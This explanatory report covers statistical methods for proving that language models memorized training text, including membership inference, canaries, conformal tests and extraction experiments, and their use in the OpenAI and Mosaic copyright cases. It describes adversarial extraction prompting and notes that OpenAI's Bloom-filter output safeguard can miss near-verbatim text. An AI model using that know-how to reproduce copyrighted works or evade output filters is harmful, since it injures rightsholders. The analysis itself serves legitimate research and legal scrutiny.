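Membership inference is a statistical test of whether an item was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to distinguish a target model's responses to its training data from its responses to other data. They tested this method on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, using data that included hospital discharge records, and found that it could identify whose records were used in training.

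For a language model, the usual evidence is a high probability of generating the text, since training makes the training texts more probable. But simple or conventional text is also probable, even if the model never saw it.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests also often flag items that merely resemble something in the training data. They imagined an auditor who uses such a test to persuade a judge or jury that a company unlawfully used sensitive data. The company could respond by showing that the test also flags many similar items that it had not used.

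Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that no membership test of this kind can give convincing proof against a commercial model. The rate a court would need is

false-positive rate = P(the test flags the work | the model was trained without the work)

To measure it directly, someone would have to train the model many times on the same data without the disputed work, and run the test on each version. Researchers do this with small models. Outsiders do not know the rest of a commercial model's training data, and even one more training run would cost too much.

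Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, most commonly texts published after the model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. These texts differ from older ones in topic and style, so a model may predict an article from 2016 better than one from 2023 only because its training data covered the events of 2016. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference. But the result then applies only to works published in that short period, the developer's stated cutoff may be wrong, and the developer may have collected a particular website years before the cutoff.

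A writer could instead compare the published work with unpublished drafts, but final versions tend to be more polished, which may be enough for a model to assign them higher probability. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still assign their text higher probability with "Harry Potter" in it, because its training data includes encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages about him. In an early lawsuit against OpenAI, authors pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books. The same problem weakens that evidence, because a model can learn a plot from Wikipedia.

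The argument matters less in a case like GEMA's or Kadrey's, where the developer accepts that it used the works. Where the developer denies using them and keeps its records closed, membership inference has a second weakness, which is that the tests become less reliable as training collections grow. Morris and colleagues, whose estimate of model capacity bears on the Suno case, predict in *How much do language models memorize?* that most modern language models have trained on too much data for the tests to be reliable on an average item.

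### Markers planted before publication

A publisher that plans ahead can avoid these difficulties. Suppose a newspaper draws a nine-digit number at random for each article and puts it in a part of the web page's code that readers do not see. An expert later compares how probable the model finds the true number and the other numbers that the newspaper might have drawn. If the model never saw the article, the rank of the true number is pure luck, and

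false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ M

where M is the number of possible markers and k is the lowest rank that the expert will accept as proof. With 1,000 possible markers and a requirement that the true one rank in the top 10, the rate is at most 1 percent. The calculation needs no knowledge of the training data, because the randomness comes from the publisher's own draw. Researchers call such markers canaries. A canary has to be meaningless, so that nobody quotes or discusses it elsewhere.

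A watermark spreads a similar signal through the wording. Software uses a random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then makes green words more likely to appear in the text. A model trained on enough of this text also learns to prefer green words. Zhang and colleagues report that experts can detect this preference when as little as 5 percent of the training text is watermarked, but that is still far more than one author could contribute to a large model's training data.

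Neither method helps with works already in circulation, including every song and photograph in the Munich and London cases. A developer that strips hidden code from web pages before training will also remove the canaries. A canary that survives proves only that the model was trained on the page, because the weights may encode the canary's number without encoding the article around it.

For works published without a marker, Zhang and colleagues accept the extraction of long passages as proof of training. They offer a rough bound:

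false-positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible outputs

The prompt "1 2 3 4" has only one plausible continuation, so a match is not evidence that the model memorized the text. A news story can continue in countless ways, so a long exact match is strong evidence of memorization unless the expert tried a huge number of prompts. But the bound on the probability of a chance match treats all plausible continuations as equally likely, and nobody can count them. An expert can instead test the model on similar text it never saw and measure how often it produces matches.

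### The five parts of an extraction procedure

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, by Cooper and colleagues, describes a repeat-after-me experiment that shows why a control is needed. A chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, exactly repeated the openings of 70.1 percent of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and 70.6 percent of 3,000 it had never seen. Someone who tested only the first group could have wrongly reported an extraction rate of 70 percent.

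In 2024 Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a computer search can find a prompt that is shorter than the text and makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version of this test on Meta's Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. That prompt contained several of Brunson's words. Llama 2 may well have memorized Gretzky's saying, but this test cannot establish that, because a remark the model never saw also passed.

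Cooper and colleagues divide any extraction procedure into five parts:

1. the model;
2. the selection rule;
3. the rule for choosing prompts;
4. the score, which measures how easily the model generates the text from those prompts, usually as a generation probability;
5. the verification rule, which determines whether the score is high enough to support a claim of memorization.

Experts often describe the first four parts but leave the fifth, the verification rule, to intuition. In the Munich cases, the judges relied on their own sense of what was too long and complex to be a coincidence.

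### The conformal test

For the fifth part, Cooper and colleagues propose a conformal test, which ranks the disputed passage among comparable ones. The expert collects a number of controls, N, that the model never saw. They should match the disputed passage in source, format and length, and the expert should choose them in the same way. The expert then scores all the passages by the same procedure and calculates a p-value:

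p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the disputed passage) ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose 4 of 999 controls score at least as high as the disputed passage. Then p = (1 + 4) ÷ (999 + 1) = 0.005. If the model had never seen the disputed passage, that passage would be one more of the same kind as the controls. It would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top five would be 5 in 1,000.

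The expert must fix the acceptable false-positive rate before seeing any scores. This result supports a claim of memorization at a rate of 0.5 percent but not at 0.1 percent, which would require the passage to beat all 999 controls. The number of controls also limits how strong any result can be. With 99 controls, p cannot fall below 0.01, however extreme the disputed passage's score is.

The test needs no special rule for a repeat-after-me prompt, which supplies a passage and asks the model to repeat it. Unseen control passages score as high as training passages under that prompt, so the expert makes no claim about what the weights contain.

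A p-value of 0.005 does not mean there is a 99.5 percent chance that the model has memorized the passage. Suppose an expert tests 10,000 passages at a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. The model has memorized 100 of them and never saw the other 9,900. Even if the test detects all 100, it will also flag about 50 of the others, so about a third of the flagged passages will be false positives.

The test's guarantee against false claims covers one passage at a time, which matters when a rightsholder screens a large catalog and sues over the strongest matches. The simplest correction would require about 100,000 controls to keep the chance of even one false claim below 5 percent across 5,000 passages. Other corrections need fewer controls but limit only the expected share of claims that are false.

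The guaranteed rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the expert might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a guaranteed rate of about 0.1 percent, the true rate is between 0.03 and 0.2 percent for 95 percent of those sets.

### Short and long matches on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the original version of OLMo 2 32B, before it was trained as a chatbot. Its developers have published its training data, so there is no dispute about what text it was trained on. The researchers took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the model's cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the exact ending.

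| Length of ending | Reproduced, training passages | False-positive floor from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor is the false-positive rate that the controls can guarantee. For 10-token endings, it is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. A match of this length, perhaps seven or eight English words, is therefore weak evidence about any one passage, since it is only about four times as common among training passages as among unseen ones. For 50-token endings, matches are about 18 times as common among training passages. That ratio is too low, because the floor is based on a single reproduced control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

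The 15 words from "Männer" fall between these two lengths. The percentages for English encyclopedia entries do not apply to German lyrics, but they show why a court should want to know the rate for a match that short.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study by Xinyue Liu and colleagues, reported that extra training can make chatbots recite large parts of copyrighted books. Its main measure counts every matching run of five or more words. Current and prospective plaintiffs who hoped to cite the study in court asked Cooper about it, so he wrote *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). He objects that such runs are far too short to show memorization, that the study tested no unseen books as controls, and that the prompts may have leaked the text. The prompts were detailed plot summaries, which could supply names and phrases that the model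 then reassembled. The objections are sound, and the Wikipedia results support the one about length. The models may still have memorized some of the books, but the reported coverage cannot separate memorization from predictable phrases.

Long passages also reveal more memorization than short ones when the expert uses probabilities instead of greedy decoding. To keep the false-positive rate at about 0.1 percent, a 10-token ending can count as evidence of memorization only if its probability is above 0.95, because the model gives many unseen endings of that length a probability near 1. For a 50-token ending, the threshold is only about 0.000009. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the researchers could support claims of memorization for 1.06 percent of the training passages using 10-token endings and 2.64 percent using 50-token endings. Greedy decoding reproduced only 0.74 percent of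 the 50-token endings.

### Four pairs of books

Copyright cases usually concern a particular book rather than a sample of Wikipedia. Cooper and colleagues therefore paired each of four books from Books3 with a later book by the same author, which served as a control. They used the sliding-window method from the earlier book study to calculate the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to every overlapping 50-token passage. They set the threshold for each training book at the highest probability of any original passage in its control, rounded up to the next power of ten.

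| Book in the training data | Later book used as the control | Threshold | Share of the training book above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* (Dan Brown) | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* (Suzanne Collins) | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* (Ta-Nehisi Coates) | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* (Joseph Finder) | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none |

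Only one passage of *Killer Instinct* exceeded its threshold, although Meta had trained the model on the book. The result for Coates's book is more than twice the 14.3 percent that the earlier study found with prompts of the same length, because that study left out text that the model had less than a 0.1 percent chance of producing.

The gap between how much of a book the model has memorized and how much it can produce in practice is largest for *The Da Vinci Code*. Although 68.5 percent of the book is above the threshold, only 12.3 percent consists of passages that the model has at least a 95 percent chance of reproducing verbatim within 100,000 attempts each. That figure rises to 18.7 percent if up to five tokens per passage may differ. For a passage right at the threshold, a 95 percent chance of success would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would last nearly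 seven times the age of the universe.

Beam search, an alternative to random sampling, recovered 10.4 percent of the book verbatim, using about as much computation per passage as 20 random attempts. Some of the recovered text would probably not have appeared in 100,000 random attempts.

### Why a single book gets no certified error rate

The conformal test relies on an unseen passage being equally likely to take any place in the ranking. But a plaintiff's book is not a random draw from a population of books, and its passages are not independent. Neighboring windows share most of their tokens, and passages from the same chapter share characters and subject matter. Tens of thousands of windows from one control book therefore do not count as tens of thousands of independent controls.

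The researchers set the threshold so that no original passage in the control book exceeds it. The false-positive rate may still be above zero, because another unseen book might contain a more predictable passage. To guarantee a rate of 1 percent when comparing whole books, an expert would need at least 99 comparable unseen books, and the disputed book would have to rank above all of them. This uncertainty may matter in American courts, where a method's known error rate can affect whether an expert may testify.

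Cooper and colleagues instead report how far the passages exceed the threshold. Raising each threshold by a factor of 100,000 still leaves 55.6 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 28.4 percent of Coates's book above it, so most of the text that exceeds the original thresholds does so by a wide margin. These margins help show how strong the evidence is, but a court cannot convert them into a probability of error.

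### Completing text that was not in the training data

Some researchers object that even a long exact match can mislead. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. For each model, they looked for 50-token sequences whose second half it could complete exactly when given the first. They found about 150,000 for their main model, which had 1.6 billion parameters. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data, trained a new model from scratch, and repeated the test. The new model still completed up to 40 percent of the deleted sequences.

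The researchers' own explanation makes this result much less of a problem for anyone who relies on extraction than it first appears. They searched the training data for near-duplicates of some randomly chosen surviving sequences and found them for every one. Many were template pages, such as surname histories that differ only in the name. When the researchers deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, which removed about 31 percent of the training data, only about 1 percent of the sequences survived. Most of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had creatively composed the missing text.

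*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion experiment on a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Many of the sequences the model had memorized were software licenses and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different copies. A novel has fewer such variants, though its famous lines may appear in reviews and collections of quotations.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately teach a model a text without giving it an intact copy. They took texts too recent for the models to have seen, including a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and produced up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. In some versions they replaced about half the tokens at random, and in others they switched letters between upper and lower case. After a little extra training on the garbled versions, several models could complete the originals word for word.

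This experiment weakens a developer's denial more than a claimant's proof. A developer could search its training data for a passage, truthfully report that it found no match of even a few consecutive tokens, and still have a model that learned the passage from altered copies.

Morris and colleagues make a more general objection. They argue that output is not necessarily proof of memorization, because people can coax a model into producing almost any text, and because a model that can do arithmetic will give the right answer to a sum it never saw. They propose measuring how much better the model predicts a text than a reference model does:

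memorized bits = log₂(max(p, r) ÷ r)

Here p is the probability the tested model assigns to the text, and r is the probability the reference model assigns to it. If p is 10⁻³ and r is 10⁻³⁰, the model has memorized about 90 bits of information about the text. If both models predict the text equally well, the result is zero.

In their experiments on real text, the researchers used as a reference a larger model trained on a much larger collection that included the tested model's training data. Such a reference may have memorized the same text, which would hide memorization in the tested model. An expert in a lawsuit would therefore want a reference model that had never seen the disputed work.

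Cooper and colleagues reply to both papers that a near-duplicate of a training text is, for practical purposes, part of the training data. They therefore argue that a model that completes a text after training on near-identical copies has memorized it, so the result is not a false positive. They add that the failure of one extraction procedure is not evidence against another that uses proper controls.

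The reply answers the deletion experiment well, since the surviving sequences had near-duplicates. It does not answer the point about arithmetic, because a model can solve a sum without having seen a near-duplicate. A matched control does answer that point. The model would solve unseen sums as easily as those in its training data, so the test would not support any claim. Both groups agree that output needs a baseline, but one compares the model with another model and the other compares the text with other texts.

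### When the controls are a poor match

A conformal test's guarantee depends on its controls, and flawed controls can bias the result in either direction. If a control contains text the model saw, it may score very high and raise the threshold, which makes memorization harder to prove. In the Wikipedia experiment, 12 of the 5,000 controls contained older text. Removing them raised the measured memorization rate from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest false-positive rate, about 0.02 percent. In the book experiment, *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so the researchers removed those passages before setting the threshold.

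Changes in language and subject matter after the cutoff can raise the false-positive rate. If new names and events make the controls harder to predict, the threshold will be too low, and the true rate may exceed the guaranteed one. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which is essentially the objection that Zhang and colleagues raised to comparisons with later texts. A date range alone does not remove it.

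The Harry Potter problem also remains. A model could learn the names and plot of *The Da Vinci Code* from other web pages, but it would have learned nothing about the plot of a 2025 novel. If this information raised the probability of three names in a passage from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, the probability of the whole passage would rise almost a millionfold, enough to move it from well below the threshold to above it. This effect is unlikely to explain most of the 68.5 percent, because the threshold already reflects the most predictable original passage in a whole control book. Using a control from the same series also helps, since some of the characters recur.

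Objections to the controls therefore matter most for passages the model gives tiny probabilities, because the case for memorization then depends entirely on comparison with the controls. They matter much less when a model readily produces long, distinctive passages from a short prompt, output that Zhang and colleagues themselves accept as proof.

For some works, no close match can exist. Because Arthur Conan Doyle can't write new Sherlock Holmes stories, an expert testing the existing ones would have to compare them with other unseen mysteries or a broad sample of English prose. Cooper and colleagues consider this acceptable if the expert explains how the controls differ. They also show a more cautious option, applying the highest threshold found for any of the books, 10⁻²¹, to all of them.

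Even perfect controls limit only false positives. A passage below the threshold does not support a claim of memorization, but the model may still encode it even if the chosen prompts do not extract it, and the test does not estimate how often this happens. Meta could not cite the result for *Killer Instinct* as proof that Llama's weights contain none of the book, because the experiment used only 50-token prompts. Longer prompts can extract far more, as they did with *Beloved*.

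## The OpenAI copyright litigation in New York

Authors and news publishers suing OpenAI in New York have prompted its models more than 250 million times to look for their own text, and OpenAI's expert has searched 20 million real conversations for it. The models reproduce almost none of the plaintiffs' work in one kind of test, but nearly 1,900 consecutive words of a novel in another. Both results can be accurate because the experts measured different things.

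In April 2025, the federal courts combined a dozen similar lawsuits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Thirteen authors, including George R.R. Martin and John Grisham, are suing alongside the Authors Guild over 212 books. The news plaintiffs are The New York Times, the Daily News and its sister papers, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, which together claim rights to more than 10.8 million articles. The lawsuits concern seven models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. In early September 2026, both sides asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, mainly on whether training these models was fair use.

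### What the experts tested

Most of the publicly available figures come from OpenAI, even those for tests that the plaintiffs' experts ran. The figures for books are in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), and those for news articles are in a separate OpenAI brief with the same title (2026), filed in the news cases. The last column of the table shows which of the four claims about a model each test mainly concerns.

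| Test | Whose expert | Result, as OpenAI reports it | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books: search of 20 million conversations | OpenAI's | 14 matches | What users receive |
| Books: search of 108 million conversations | Authors' side | 31 matches | What users receive |
| Books: more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all asking a model to continue a passage | Authors' | Longest match 1,899 words | What someone can extract, and what the weights encode |
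| News: search of 20 million conversations | OpenAI's | 24 matches | What users receive |
| News: prompts about 710 random articles | OpenAI's | No matches in over 68,000 outputs | What users receive |
| News: more than 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 articles | OpenAI's | 2.3% of the text on average | What someone can extract |
| News: more than 250 million prompts | Publishers' | Partial matches for under 2.6% of articles | What someone can extract, and what the weights encode |

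None of these figures is a generation probability or comes with a matched control. The remaining claim is that the works were in the training data. For the purposes of its motion, OpenAI does not dispute that it trained some of the models on at least one of the books.

### Conversations, answers or books

The 20 million conversations contain 95 million ChatGPT outputs. OpenAI's expert found 14 that reproduced text from the books verbatim or nearly so. How rare such reproduction appears depends on the total with which those 14 are compared.

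| 14 matches divided by | Result |
|---|---|
| 95 million outputs | 0.000015% |
| 20 million conversations | 0.00007% |
| 212 books | Up to 6.6%, if each match came from a different book |

OpenAI emphasizes the rate per conversation, which is so low partly because few people ask ChatGPT for the text of these books. Suppose 2,000 of the 20 million conversations included such a request. If all 14 matches came from those conversations, users who asked for the text would have received some of it 0.7 percent of the time, which is 10,000 times the rate OpenAI reports. An expert could count the requests and calculate the real figure.

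The logs are strong evidence for OpenAI on market harm, though. Twelve of the matches had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. In total, ChatGPT gave users at most 573 words from the plaintiffs' books in 95 million outputs. At the same rate, ten billion conversations would produce about 7,000 matches, but nobody could read a novel that way because most would be a sentence or two long and they would be scattered among different users.

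In the book brief, OpenAI writes that no match exceeded 0.017 percent of a book. A 122-word passage would fall within that limit only if the book had more than 700,000 words, over twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*. The passage may come from an omnibus edition, or one of the two numbers may be wrong.

In the news cases, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim matches in the same 20 million conversations. If those conversations were a random sample, the true rate would be between about 15 and 36 matches per 20 million, allowing only for sampling error. The publishers' experts reported similar or lower rates, from 0.000002 percent for The Intercept to 0.00011 percent for the Times and the Daily News papers. The longest verbatim matches that OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words long.

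A low rate of matches between chat logs and articles is very weak evidence about the weights, which may encode a passage that no user ever requests. A match may also come from an article that the user pasted in or that ChatGPT fetched from the web, rather than from the weights.

### The longest passage from *A Game of Thrones*

The authors' expert gave the models passages from the plaintiffs' books and told them to continue them word for word. After more than 5.3 million prompts, the longest match was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI calls this method "brute force" and points out that the passage is only 0.62 percent of the book.

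The match is nevertheless very strong evidence that the weights of at least one model encode the passage, provided that the prompt did not contain the matching words. The passage has about 2,500 tokens. Even if the expert had used all 5.3 million prompts to try to extract it and sampled the outputs at random, the model would have needed an average probability of about 0.994 per token to be expected to produce it once. If the expert used greedy decoding, the correct token must have been the most probable one about 2,500 times in a row. A chance match of this length is therefore implausible even across millions of prompts, although using that many does make a memorized passage easier to find.

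The 0.62 percent figure covers only the longest unbroken match, which a single wrong word ends, so it does not measure how much of the book the weights encode. If a model reproduced 99.5 percent of the words in a 300,000-word novel, with its mistakes scattered at random, its longest perfect run would be only about 1,500 words, or 0.5 percent of the book. There is no reason to think that OpenAI's models can recite *A Game of Thrones* this well, but the longest match alone cannot rule it out. The coverage measure from the study of books in Llama avoids this problem.

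### Two small samples of news articles

OpenAI's expert asked the models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. This is useful evidence about what happens when people ask about an article, but it is weaker than 68,000 independent tests would be, because the expert tested each article nearly 100 times. If 0.4 percent of the 10.8 million articles, or about 43,000, would have produced a match, a random sample of 710 would still have about a 6 percent chance of including none of them.

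The second study used a more intensive method to extract text, with about 500 adversarial prompts for each of 19 articles. On average, it recovered 2.3 percent of an article. That average could come from a sentence of each article, or from nearly half of one article and nothing from the other 18. If the models had heavily memorized one article in 20, a random sample of 19 would include none of those articles 38 percent of the time.

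The sample also gives small outlets a lot of weight, because the expert drew one article from each of 19 outlets. The Times owns more than half of the asserted articles, but if it counted as a single outlet, it supplied only one of the 19 in the sample. Its articles may also appear more often across the web, which would make memorization more likely.

### One result stated in five ways

Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis ran the largest test. They used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on GPT models that OpenAI has not released, with settings available only to software developers. According to OpenAI, they recovered text from fewer than 2.6 percent of these publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4 percent of each of those articles.

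PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* adds that, by OpenAI's account, the plaintiffs' own experts place only 6.3 million of the articles in the training data. If the three groups that ran the test own nearly all of the 10.8 million articles, and articles are about equally long, the same result can take any of these forms:

| Way of stating the result | Upper limit |
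|---|---|
| Share of all asserted articles with a match | 2.6% |
| Number of articles with a match | About 280,000 |
| Share of the 6.3 million articles said to be in the training data | About 4.5% |
| Share of all the asserted text | About 0.11% |
| Number of words recovered, at 800 words per article | About 10 million |

The low percentages suggest that these prompts could not extract most of the articles. As with the books in Llama, though, an average can hide extremes. The Times's examples, in which GPT-4 continued articles for hundreds of words, suggest that some matches are much longer than average.

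OpenAI compares the 4.4 percent with the 16 percent of a book that experts extracted in the Google Books case. The comparison is fair on market harm, because it concerns how much text someone can obtain. It is less informative about memorization, because Google's computers held the entire books even though the search results displayed little of the text.

The number of memorized articles among the 280,000 depends on the length of the matches. At 800 words per article, 4.4 percent is about 35 words, or roughly 50 tokens. A single run of that length would be good evidence of memorization, but a model could produce several short phrases totaling 35 words just because they are predictable. News articles also share official statements and wire copy, so a model may have learned the words from another outlet. A matched control would help distinguish these cases.

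### The plaintiffs' own case

The plaintiffs' motions rely mainly on what OpenAI copied and less on what its models reproduce. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) seeks judgment on the copies OpenAI made when downloading books from the pirate library LibGen and when training its models. It also argues that books written with AI are flooding the market for the plaintiff authors' own.

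The authors argue that training encodes a book's word choice, sentence structure and other expressive elements in the model's weights, and they quote an OpenAI presentation saying that the training objective makes models "want to regurgitate" their training text. The quote is a fair informal description of training, but it applies to all the training data, so it can't show which books the models memorized. The section on what the models reproduce for users might offer more specific evidence, but nearly all of it is redacted in the public version.

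OpenAI denies that its models "store any particular excerpt" during training, but a few pages later it accepts that a model may encode a passage that is repeated hundreds of times in training, and that researchers call this memorization. It uses "regurgitation" for the later output of such a passage, although in Munich it had treated memorization and regurgitation as the same thing. It now says that memorization is highly unusual and results mainly from repetition across many websites. Such repetition may explain why the weights encode a passage, but it gives no reason to doubt that they do.

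The publishers' 92-page motion includes a different kind of text comparison. According to PPC Land, the Times and the Daily News papers seek judgment only for articles that closely match a copy in OpenAI's or Microsoft's possession. At least 80 percent of an article's three-word sequences must appear in that copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. The publishers leave weaker matches for a jury. This test can prove that the companies copied an article, but it does not measure whether a model memorized it.

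The publishers have held back their claims about ChatGPT's outputs until the court decides whether to penalize OpenAI over missing evidence, and for now are pressing such claims only against Microsoft. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they replied to the defendants' motions on October 23. They argued that the companies had copied the articles in full for a purpose too similar to that of the originals, and that the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news articles in order to generalize. OpenAI opposed the publishers' motion the same day, again citing the 24 matches in 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

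### How safeguards affect the evidence

OpenAI describes four safeguards against regurgitation, which affect the evidence in different ways.

1. Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data.
2. Training settings discourage the model from relying on individual examples. For instance, the software does not reuse an excerpt until it has gone through the whole collection.
3. Refusal training teaches the finished model to decline requests for copyrighted text.
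4. An output filter checks answers as the model generates them.

Deduplication and the training settings reduce how much the weights memorize. As with Llama, refusal training can leave memorized text in the weights, and the output filter does not change the weights.

The filter is a Bloom filter, which checks whether a sequence is on a list without storing the list. Several mathematical functions each convert the sequence into a position in a long row of bits. Adding a sequence to the filter sets the bits at its positions to 1. To check an answer, the software calculates the positions for each sequence in it. If any bit at a sequence's positions is 0, that sequence is not on the list. If all are 1, it very probably is, and the service can block the answer. Because changing a word normally changes the positions, this kind of filter can miss near-verbatim text.

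OpenAI could not check every answer against its entire training data, so it ran tests to find the sequences its models were most likely to regurgitate and put those on the filter's list. Any logs from after the filter was introduced therefore exclude many of the most likely matches. They are still good evidence of what users received, but they contain less regurgitated text than the models would have produced without the filter.

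The tests behind the filter may be better evidence of memorization than any chat log. In a motion filed on July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) described an OpenAI effort called Project Giraffe. They say OpenAI searched its training data for Times articles and kept only the text that a model was likely to regurgitate, using a minimum likelihood as the cutoff. This would have given OpenAI a list of specific passages that it considered at risk of regurgitation. The description comes from OpenAI's opponents, and the public version of the motion redacts most of the details.

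In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence, ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before the filter, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. The authors' side probably found its 31 matches among these logs and the 20 million other conversations, 108 million in total.

If the authors' 31 matches include the 14 that OpenAI's expert found, the 88 million older conversations contain 17, or about one in five million, compared with about one in 1.4 million in the 20 million sample. This difference does not mean that the filter increased regurgitation, because the two sides may have counted matches differently, people may have used ChatGPT differently, and refusal training was already in place when the service launched. OpenAI could measure the filter's effect directly by giving the same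 model the same prompts with the filter on and off.

### The fight over the chat logs

The publishers asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. They agreed to start with the 20 million that OpenAI had proposed, but OpenAI then declined to hand over the full sample. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to remove information that could identify users and hand over the full sample. In its memorandum of December 10, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would require disclosing private information on a scale "irreconcilable" with the rule that evidence requests be proportionate. Judge Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026.

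By then, OpenAI had produced a version with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang called that version "unusable". OpenAI supplied one with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. Redacting names to protect privacy makes searches for copied text less accurate, because news articles contain many of the names that a privacy tool removes. If the tool deletes a name in the middle of a copied paragraph, a search may find two short matches or none. The News Plaintiffs say that the remaining redactions still hamper their searches.

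Their July motion asks for sanctions, the penalties a court can impose for withholding or destroying evidence. They allege that OpenAI:

- compressed tens of billions of conversations, which made them unsearchable
- destroyed virtually all records of developers' use of its models
- deleted billions of conversations that users had erased or chosen not to save
- kept deleting logs after Judge Wang ordered it to preserve them on May 13, 2025

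The news outlets also say that OpenAI told the court it had no tool to search its logs for their articles, although by June 2023 it had assembled 78 million searchable conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI did not immediately comment on the sanctions motion, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). It later replied that the 78 million conversations had been available for inspection since April 2025. It had also described such collections as incomplete and unrepresentative.

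The publishers also complain that OpenAI replaced 10 percent of the 20 million conversations they had selected. The motion attributes just over a million replacements to deletions and 731,402 to a processing error, a total closer to 9 percent. Replacements on this scale would not by themselves hide widespread regurgitation. For the true regurgitation rate to be ten times the measured rate, the replaced tenth would need a rate about 90 times that of the rest. The publishers' more plausible complaint is that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. That shortage affects the claims about web browsing more than those about memorization.

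Losing whole categories of logs is more serious, because no statistical adjustment can establish what the missing logs contained. A sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations cannot represent developers, who can choose settings that make extraction easier. It also cannot represent people who chose not to save their chats, if those people asked for different things.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs. They also want it to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, and to tell the jury so. Such a finding would penalize OpenAI for its conduct without measuring its outputs or establishing what the weights encode. Judge Wang put off an earlier request for sanctions in March, and the July motion was still pending in September.

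### The state of the case in November 2026

By November 11, 2026, Judge Stein had not ruled on the summary judgment motions. Five days earlier he had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals, according to Hendrix. The US Justice Department had already filed a brief supporting OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sided with neither party. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the foundation argued that training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not.

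Judge Stein could decide whether training was fair use without deciding what the weights contain, as Judge Chhabria did in the Meta case. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported in September that Stein was expected to rule within months on whether all or major parts of the case should go to trial in 2027.

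## The Mosaic case: whether a memorization expert may testify

On December 18, 2026, Judge Charles Breyer of the federal court in San Francisco will hear arguments over whether an expert may testify that a company's language models memorized authors' books. The expert used one language model to judge the output of others. The authors offering his testimony say this method is sound, while the defendants say it is not expertise at all.

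*In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* is a proposed class action by authors against MosaicML, which released the MPT family of language models in 2023, and Databricks, which bought MosaicML that July. According to Saveri Law Firm's *Databricks, Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement*, written by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the MPT training data included Books3, the pirated collection that Meta also used. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) reports that MosaicML admits downloading Books3. Evidence of memorization therefore matters mainly for fair use, as in the Meta case, and not for proving that the developer copied the books.

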